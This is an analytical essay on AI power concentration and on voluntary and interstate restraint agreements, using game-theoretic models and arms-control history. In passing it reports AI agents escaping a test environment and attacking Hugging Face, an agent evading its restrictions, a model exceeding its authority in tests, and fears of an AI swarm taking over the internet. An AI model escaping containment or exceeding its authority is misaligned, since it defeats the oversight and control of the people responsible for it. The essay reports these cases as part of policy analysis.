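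Forethought also recommends technically enforced conditions on how customers use AI. Such conditions could stop a president from misusing a system even after he had dismissed the officials who objected. But if a company can switch off a country's military AI, its chief executive has extraordinary leverage. Requiring the company, a court and a legislative committee to agree before anyone could switch it off would reduce that leverage, but it would also slow the response to an emergency.

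Each of these remedies gives someone a new power to inspect, refuse or interrupt. That power is less dangerous when it is narrow, when several groups must agree to use it and when none of them can use it to give orders. Parliament's control over the army after 1689 met the last condition, since Parliament could withhold consent without commanding troops itself.

### The scramble for power

80,000 Hours fears that a warning about a takeover may cause one by prompting elites to try to take over first. A small model gives an estimate of how much suspicion this would take. Suppose two elites share power equally, and each values sole control at 1, losing at 0 and its half share at √(1/2), or about 0.71. If only one tries to take over, it has a 60% chance of gaining sole control and the other has a 20% chance. If both try, each has a 40% chance. In the remaining cases, neither gains anything.

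If one elite thinks the other will move with probability *p*, waiting is worth 0.71(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p* and moving is worth 0.6(1 − *p*) + 0.4*p*. Waiting is better as long as *p* is below about 35%. But if AI raises a lone mover's chance of success to 70%, waiting is better only when *p* is below about 3%. Both elites would still prefer to share power, but even a slight suspicion that the other will move could lead either of them to move first.

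How a government introduces a remedy can affect this suspicion. Suppose a president has much better AI than the legislature, and a new law will give legislators equal access in six months. The law will eventually remove the president's advantage, but it gives a president who fears prosecution a reason to act before then. Transferring access in smaller, more frequent steps would make the last chance to act less obvious. Delays before anyone can change whom a military system obeys would also help, because they would give others time to respond and reduce the benefit of moving first.

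Public warnings are less likely to provoke a scramble for power if they come with limits that apply to every contender. If Alder's chief executive tells the government only that Birch might seize power, officials may want to take control of Birch. If both companies accept the same audits and the government accepts limits on its own use of AI, all three have less to fear from waiting. Secret preparations against a suspected usurper make a scramble more likely, because outsiders can mistake them for preparations for a coup.

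Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power. Some would be harder to remove because they don't depend on one person's consent, and others because people had come to see them as reasonable and not burdensome. Safeguards could also deny a leader the clear opportunity that turns a vague ambition into a plan. Forethought argues that they must be in place before AI can meaningfully assist a coup. Elites should also find them easier to accept at that stage, because those who might later want to remove them don't yet know whether they will need protection themselves.

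## Judging restraint agreed among AI companies

Many of the safeguards against a power grab require AI companies to accept audits or share access to their best systems. These companies have so far made few promises about power, but they have made several about slowing down, and those promises are the best evidence of whether they can bind themselves or one another. An assessor can ask five questions about any such promise:

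1. Whom does it bind?
2. What does it limit, and could an outsider tell when someone had exceeded the limit?
3. Who checks?
4. What does a company lose by breaking it?
5. Who stays outside it, and could they undo its effect?

If the company Alder promises to develop AI "carefully", nobody can tell when it has broken the promise. A pledge by Alder and Birch to keep training runs below a stated size is much clearer, but it achieves little if Cedar, a third company, exceeds that size.

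### Promises that one company makes alone

OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and help it. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and how close that rival is, and it loses nothing by choosing the answers that let it keep competing. In late 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

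Anthropic made a more definite pledge in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. Anthropic set the thresholds, judged whether its models had reached them and could change the policy, which it did in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

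The new condition is understandable, since a pause by one of several evenly matched companies may change only which one leads. But the condition also makes a pause under the policy unlikely, because the lead changes often.

A step that one company takes alone can still influence its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This gives a company some reason to keep a promise that nobody can enforce. He concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

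### A letter and three proposals

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories did not ask anyone to pause and disagreed about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the tools themselves before the government stepped in.

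The letter was not binding, but it was useful because staff at each company could see that senior people at rival companies worried about the same thing. That helps if each company would hold back as long as the others did (an assurance game), but not if each would do better by going ahead whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma).

Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September, along with AI's growing role in building its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

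- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Amodei thought such evaluators would also make it possible to check later promises, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

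Dario Amodei's rivals agreed with different parts of his plan. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI and said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

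Musk's version could make power more concentrated. If a company keeps improving its AI but stops releasing it, the public is safer from misuse, but the company's leaders gain a growing advantage over everyone else. Forethought describes this kind of exclusive access as one of the routes to a coup.

By December, the first step was under way. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers had had access to new Claude models since mid-October, with privileges similar to employees'. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies with letting evaluators in but says they have not given the full access they promised, in order to protect their intellectual property. This limitation is serious because the methods a company most wants to hide from competitors may be the ones that most affect its speed.

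The second step had led to talks but no limit on speed. In September, International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported, citing The Information, that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing a joint safety body. In his November essay, Amodei called for a federal law requiring risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI builds its successors, and safety standards that companies must meet before advancing further. In Punto Informatico's view, the new Democratic majority in Congress improves the chances of such a law, but Donald Trump can veto it.

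### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also known as xAI) signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous behaviour, has an internal team check the monitoring, hires an outside auditor, and asks an independent committee of its board to review the results.

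The accord covers more of the leading companies than any earlier promise, but it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises its terms as pressing ahead and policing yourself. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no formal enforcement mechanism and that its controls do not appear to cover the wider industry. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive claims, might still pursue a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord but secretly ignored it.

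The signatories set their first deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines of 31 December for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. Each company also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the January date. Folha de Pernambuco adds that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, so it was too soon to judge whether the companies would meet them.

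| Promise | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks | Cost of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI | Competing with a project close to AGI | OpenAI | Reputation |
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge | Anthropic, until February 2026 | Training without adequate safeguards | Mainly Anthropic | Reputation |
| Employees' letter | Nobody | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Secrecy about safety practices | The evaluators | Reputation |
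| White House accord | Six companies | Nothing about speed | Auditors the companies hire | Reputation, perhaps action over false claims |

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did hold back several times in 2026, though none of the promises in the table required it.

| Month | Company | What it held back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and concerns about a new model |
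| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments for several weeks, and external cybersecurity tests | Security incidents, including its own |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent evaded its restrictions, and the new model exceeded its authority in tests |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

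OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses, and Reuters and the Associated Press reported the September ones. Failures inside the companies explain most of this restraint, and neither law nor an agreement with a rival caused any of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both held back in August, each to fix its own problems rather than to match the other.

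Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the November delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Only Anthropic knows for certain when training would otherwise have begun, although the METR researchers may be able to check.

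It is too early to say whether rivals will match that delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost and therefore a weak source, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, before Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, so Google had no announced delay to match. Better evidence would be a rival postponing a training run in early 2027 and citing Anthropic's delay as a reason.

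The earlier pauses don't appear to have ruined any company's competitive position. Anthropic took the lead on Epoch AI's index in November, about ten weeks after announcing its August pause. OpenAI then caught up, despite having paused twice. We can't tell how far ahead either would have been without pausing, and both continued much of their other work. How much the November delay set Anthropic back may not be clear until it releases the postponed model.

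Investors did not obviously punish that delay either. Gupta, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, although AI stocks had fallen after September's calls for a slowdown. A single day's price movement is weak evidence against the idea that shareholders will always penalise a company that waits.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental rule that may matter more than the delay. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to set the wait at 60 to 90 days. The table shows how many generations of AI a company could build in a year if each generation must help build the next and no such work happens during the wait.

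| Days of work per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73 | 19 | 3.8 |

Like the three-week staff review at Alder and Birch, the wait matters more as AI speeds up the rest of the work. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four model generations a year, even if the rest of the work took no time. The limit would be looser in practice because the company could keep using its previous model while it waited.

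Unlike Musk's suggestion of withholding releases, this rule also restricts what a company does in private, so it could slow the growth of a decisive lead. But Amodei proposed it to keep AI under human control, and most of the restraint of 2026 had the same aim. None of these steps required a chief executive to give up authority or a leading company to share its advantage. They are evidence of whether companies can coordinate against a danger they all fear, but provide little evidence of whether company leaders would agree to share power.

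### How a slowdown could protect the leaders

An agreement to slow down might concentrate power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts the warning by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about a commercial race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked others to slow down. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

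Smaller companies have more direct reasons to object. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects whoever has the strongest model today to dominate the market under an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, says that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of companies that already have the most computing power, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, warns that smaller rivals could end up selling themselves to the leaders or closing. These critics, like the leading companies, have commercial or political positions of their own.

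The economics of cartels, groups of companies that agree to compete less, supports part of their case. Suppose four AI companies equally split a market worth 60 a year, and each spends 10 a year on new models. Each makes a profit of 60/4 − 10 = 5. If all four halve their spending and sales stay the same, each company's profit doubles to 60/4 − 5 = 10, even if the slowdown makes nobody safer.

The extra profit disappears if customers respond by spending less or going elsewhere. If the four companies' total sales fall to 40, each earns 40/4 − 5 = 5 again. Cedar, a company outside the agreement, could cause such a fall by continuing to improve its own models. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) identifies the entry of new competitors as one of the main problems cartels face.

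An agreement meant only to improve safety is just as vulnerable to companies that don't join. The four therefore have both a good reason (safety) and a bad one (limiting competition) to want the government to bind Cedar too, and their public arguments could be the same in either case. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned about companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create a "moat" against competition.

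A safety agreement among AI companies would also resemble a cartel in how it is enforced. George Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) explains that cartel members are tempted to cheat in secret, so the cartel needs ways to detect cheating. Evaluators embedded in the companies could detect violations of a safety agreement. A clear limit, regular inspections and a penalty for cheating make restraint more credible, but a cartel would need them too.

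### The consumers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs date most of the coordination to 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other leaders replied, and cite the employees' July letter as an early sign of it.

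The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together how fast to compete. They accept that each company may slow down alone, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The court held that competitors could not justify the restriction by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. That precedent would make a private agreement among AI companies on the pace of development legally risky, even if they sincerely wanted to prevent a disaster.

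But the plaintiffs must first prove that an agreement existed. The public replies to Amodei set no common speed, date or penalty, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. Private messages could provide stronger evidence. The reports on the lawsuit appeared in the days after it was filed, before any court had assessed its claims, so they show only that the risk of being sued is real.

Amodei had anticipated this problem and, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, asked the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies could tell one another how an AI system had escaped its restrictions, and each could then fix its own systems and still compete. But if they discussed launch dates, they could use the waiver to protect their profits.

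### Limits that let others catch up

Not every slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage. Suppose Alder's AI capability equals 24 months of progress at the normal speed, and Cedar's equals 18. The table gives their capabilities after a year.

| Rule during the year | Alder | Cedar | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Everyone stops | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Everyone works at half speed | 30 | 24 | 6 |
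| Nobody goes beyond 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Bellamy's objection applies to a rule that stops everyone. Halving everyone's speed also hurts Cedar, which would then need a year instead of six months to reach Alder's starting point. A common ceiling holds back only companies that have reached it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose a ban on superintelligence. The ban would work like a ceiling, though probably one well above today's models.

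A ceiling has a drawback too. Once Cedar catches up, more companies can break the limit, and the race models suggest that races among more companies are more dangerous. Regulators would also need to define the ceiling by what a system can do or the risk it poses, because a company could stay below a limit based only on computing power and still build a dangerous system with better methods.

The cost of compliance can protect the leading companies even when the rule is neutral. A $50 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion and half the revenue of one earning $100 million. Exempting systems well below the frontier would help, as would a public fund for testing. Smaller companies should also have a say in setting the standards, which would be harder if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had designed the body that sets them.

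Other choices could help keep safety measures from protecting companies' market positions. Evaluators could report to a public agency without passing one company's methods to another. Limits could expire unless legislators renewed them, so that a temporary emergency did not give companies a permanent advantage. Leading companies that wanted time for safety could keep making existing models cheaper and faster, which would benefit customers and show that the companies were not simply trying to compete less.

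A law would bind outsiders and remove the need for a private agreement, but it would give officials considerable power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objecting that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would hold a "kill switch". A president could reward a loyal company with a licence to train AI or deny one to a critic. Clear criteria and appeals to an independent court would reduce that danger.

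### When one supplier refuses

The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, has used its power against an AI company that insisted on limits. Anthropic wanted to keep contractual restrictions on how the military used Claude. The disputed uses were autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. In March 2026, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to stop contractors from using the company's products.

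Anthropic challenged both decisions and won one case. In August, a judge in California found that the department had engaged in "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that, under the ruling, the department could still reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but it could not use the dispute to cut the company off from unrelated business.

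In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, even if Anthropic had no hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could use the same law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

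The five questions show why such a refusal achieves little by itself. Anthropic's limits bind only Anthropic, and the department can look for another supplier. Suppose five companies could provide a system for a use that worries them, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that all five refuse is 33%. If fear of exclusion lowers each company's chance of refusal to 50%, the chance that all five refuse falls to 3%. Buying from several companies can protect a government against one supplier's hidden loyalty, but it also makes it easier for the government to bypass a supplier that refuses on ethical grounds.

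A joint refusal would be much more effective, though it could expose the companies to another antitrust suit. It would also let a few chief executives decide what an elected government may do with its army. A law against particular uses would avoid both problems, because it would bind the department whichever company supplied the AI. But Congress would have to pass it, possibly over a veto by the president, who commands the army.

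## Judging restraint agreed among states

Congress could make every American AI company accept the same limits, but nobody can make the United States and China do so. Each government must itself check whether the other is keeping an agreement and punish any breach. Governments therefore sometimes turn down agreements that would benefit both sides.

### Why states reject deals that would help both

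War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that fight could usually both have done better by dividing what they fought over according to the likely outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to agree on such a division. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to misrepresent it, or be unable to bind themselves to the terms.

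Suppose two states, Arden and Belmar, dispute something worth 100. If they went to war, each would have a 50% chance of winning and would lose 10 in the fighting. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from war, so both would prefer any settlement that gives each more than 40.

Now suppose Arden has a secret weapon and knows that its chance of winning is really 80%. It expects 70 from a war and won't accept less. Belmar still expects 40, so it won't concede more than 60, and the talks fail. Arden can't convince Belmar by announcing its strength, because a weak state would make the same claim. It could demonstrate the weapon, but Belmar might then copy it or find a defence. A government with secret AI far ahead of any public model would face the same problem.

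The other problem can arise even if neither state has secrets. Suppose both states know that each has an even chance of winning a war today and that Arden's chance will rise to 90% within a year. Arden offers a permanent equal split. But in a year it will expect 80 from a war, so it will have no reason to leave Belmar more than 20. Belmar gets 40 by attacking now, so it attacks, although a lasting split would have given each state 50. With these numbers, Belmar attacks whenever it expects Arden's chance to rise above 70%, unless Arden can hand over enough today in a form it can't take back later.

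Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as being the first state to build superintelligence. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are another case of states being unable to commit. For example, one of two rival states could build superintelligence first and compensate the other, if it could be trusted to do so.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and concludes that both problems, especially the inability to commit, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. This risk depends on the trailing state believing that it will soon be helpless. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks. The same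 belief should make a desperate attack less likely.

### How quickly a breach must come to light

States that can't bind themselves may still keep an agreement if they would gain less by breaking it, which depends on how long cheating can go unpunished. Suppose the payoffs from the repeated prisoner's dilemma are now earned every month. A state gets 5 for cheating on one that complies, both get 3 each for mutual restraint, and both get 1 each once they have abandoned the agreement. The discount factor is 0.9 a month.

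Permanent restraint is again worth 30. A state that cheats for *k* months before its rival finds out and responds gets 5 in each of those months and 1 in every later month, which is worth

50 − 40 × 0.9^*k*.

Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if 0.9^*k* is 0.5 or more. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, the agreement holds only if the rival finds a breach within six months. The table shows how this limit changes with patience and the temptation to cheat.

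| Discount factor per month | Longest delay if cheating pays 5 | Longest delay if cheating pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 0.9 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 0.95 | 13 months | 5 months |
| 0.99 | 68 months | 28 months |

These delays include the time it takes to respond. If a treaty requires two months of consultation before anyone may retaliate, inspectors have only four of the six months to find the breach.

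Surprise inspections can work even when most of them find nothing. Let *d* be the chance of discovering a continuing breach in any month. The value *V* of cheating is then

*V* = 5 + 0.9[10*d* + (1 − *d*)*V*],

because a state that is caught gets 1 a month from then on, worth 10 in total. Setting *V* equal to 30 gives *d* = 1/9, so an 11% chance of discovery each month is enough to deter cheating. The average breach would last nine months, but a cheat might also be caught in the first month, and the early months matter most.

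Late discovery is more dangerous when a breach could produce a decisive lead. If each month that a breach goes undiscovered also brings a 10% chance of a permanent lead worth 5 a month, the necessary chance of discovery rises to 19%.

### Washington, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning battleships they could hardly afford. In February 1922, they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The five powers scrapped ships, capped the size of new ones and, with a few exceptions, agreed to build no more for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed not to strengthen their bases on many Pacific islands, which made a smaller fleet more acceptable to Japan.

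Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and learned that it would settle for 60%, so the American negotiators held out for that. Espionage revealed information that might have prevented a deal if it had stayed private, though it also helped the United States get better terms.

The treaty had no inspectors, but it hardly needed them for battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval officers could watch. Rivals would have had time to respond before a cheating state could use a new ship. But the treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, so states competed to build those until the London treaty of 1930 limited them too.

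Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later. Japan's reasons were mostly political. Many naval officers resented its smaller share, and their influence grew as the army and navy gained power over civilian ministers. In November 1930, a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, whose government had accepted the London limits. The main threat to the treaty came from people inside Japan who could remove those who had signed it, and an assessor who checked only whether each country could count the others' ships would have missed that threat.

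### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the mines. The authority would inspect all countries, and no member of the United Nations Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

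The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and controls would come later.

Each order left one country exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and could decide that the controls were not yet good enough. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could tell whether the Soviet Union was building any. Neither could rely on the other to carry out the later step. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

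We can't tell whether a better sequence of steps would have saved the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union also objected to losing its veto, and Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms.

Small steps can reduce this kind of exposure. Suppose each side loses 6 by making all its concessions and gains 10 from the other's. If one side concedes everything first, the other can avoid its own loss of 6 by giving nothing back. If they exchange concessions in ten equal steps, the side that goes first risks only 0.6 at a time. The other side would avoid a loss of 0.6 by cheating in the first step but give up a net gain of 0.4 in each of the nine remaining steps, or 3.6 in all. The last step remains a problem because a side that cheats then has no later gains to lose. Some concessions also can't be divided into steps. For example, a country that has shown inspectors where its secret laboratories are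 can't take the information back.

### Moscow, 1972

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. One allowed each country two sites for defence against ballistic missiles, with up to 100 interceptors each. The other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 launchers on land and the United States 1,054, partly because the United States was ahead in other areas, such as bombers and warheads per missile.

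Each country checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other equipment, which the agreements called "national technical means". Each promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or hide weapons from it, and a joint commission discussed suspected violations. Neither had to admit inspectors or trust a neutral authority, so they no longer had to settle whether inspection or disarmament should come first, the question that had divided them in 1946.

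But satellites couldn't show what was inside a missile. The freeze covered launchers and left out warheads, and both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, so the number of warheads rose for years.

Discovering a violation didn't always settle the argument either. In 1983, the United States found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defence didn't allow one. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space and admitted the violation only in 1989. The treaty survived the dispute because a single radar did not give the Soviet Union a decisive lead. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice.

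### What carries over to AI

AI has some parts that are as visible as a battleship and others that are harder to see than a warhead.

| What an agreement might limit | What a rival could observe | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Missile silos |
| Production of advanced chips | A few very specialised factories | Shipyards |
| Methods of training AI | Little without access to staff or code | Warheads inside a missile |
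| Use of AI to make military decisions | Almost nothing from outside | None of the three |

Visible limits can push competition into whatever they leave out, as earlier limits did with cruisers and warheads. If two governments limited only the number of chips, they could compete on training methods instead. Those methods can also leak, and a thief can copy a finished AI model far faster than anyone could build a second fleet.

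Ownership differs too. Governments owned their navies and missile forces, whereas companies own most of the advanced AI systems and much of the hardware. A government that signed an agreement would first have to find out what its own companies were doing.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. They probably sacrificed little by agreeing. A leader who lets a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war gives up the most important decision a leader has, so each had reason to keep that control regardless of what the other did. The statement may have reassured officials on each side, but neither country can see whether the other is complying.

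The United States and China held no official AI talks for more than two years after May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state groups.

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that talks had taken place by 24 September. Trump and Xi then met in Washington and announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, although the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik,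 Bessent said in November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

An incident channel could help with the problem of private information. If AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing would have to judge whether this was an accident or an attack. Suppose that half of such intrusions are accidents, that Washington always reports an accident, and that after a deliberate attack it would falsely claim an accident 40% of the time. If Washington reported an accident, there would then be a 71% chance that it was one. Suppose Washington also had to hand over the agents' logs and help stop them, and would do so after every accident but only 5% of deliberate attacks. The chance would then rise to 95%. The channel is much more useful if a warning comes with evidence that an attacker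 wouldn't want to share.

Washington can't report an accident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly argues that unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on the results, the leaders' support for the dialogue as a whole produces "a channel rather than a process".

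Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Chinese state media, Xi said more generally that AI must always remain under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how it will work.

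In describing the terms, Bessent didn't define a major military action or say how much a person must do to count as involved. The Israeli officer who spent about 20 seconds on each target chosen by an AI system was involved in every decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said China's armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their adversaries, and such an advantage would be one of the first things a strict rule would take away.

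None of these statements limits how fast either country develops AI. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Chinese ministries opposed the restriction. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although The Standard's *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules* reports that he also told Fox News he would work with Xi on reasonable safety rules.

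This mixture makes sense if both leaders fear accidents while the United States hopes to stay ahead and China hopes to catch up. They can exchange warnings without agreeing on how much computing power each country may have. Even agreements about accidents can be slow. In early December, the two armed forces had still not completed a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

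### Finding and counting chips

A limit on computing power would be much easier to check than a promise about military decisions. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the checking into three tasks: making sure known chips do nothing forbidden, bringing all new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden.

They think the first two tasks are technically feasible. Inspectors could watch known sites with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun some declared work to see whether the results match. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the site switched off. New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced ones, three companies make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

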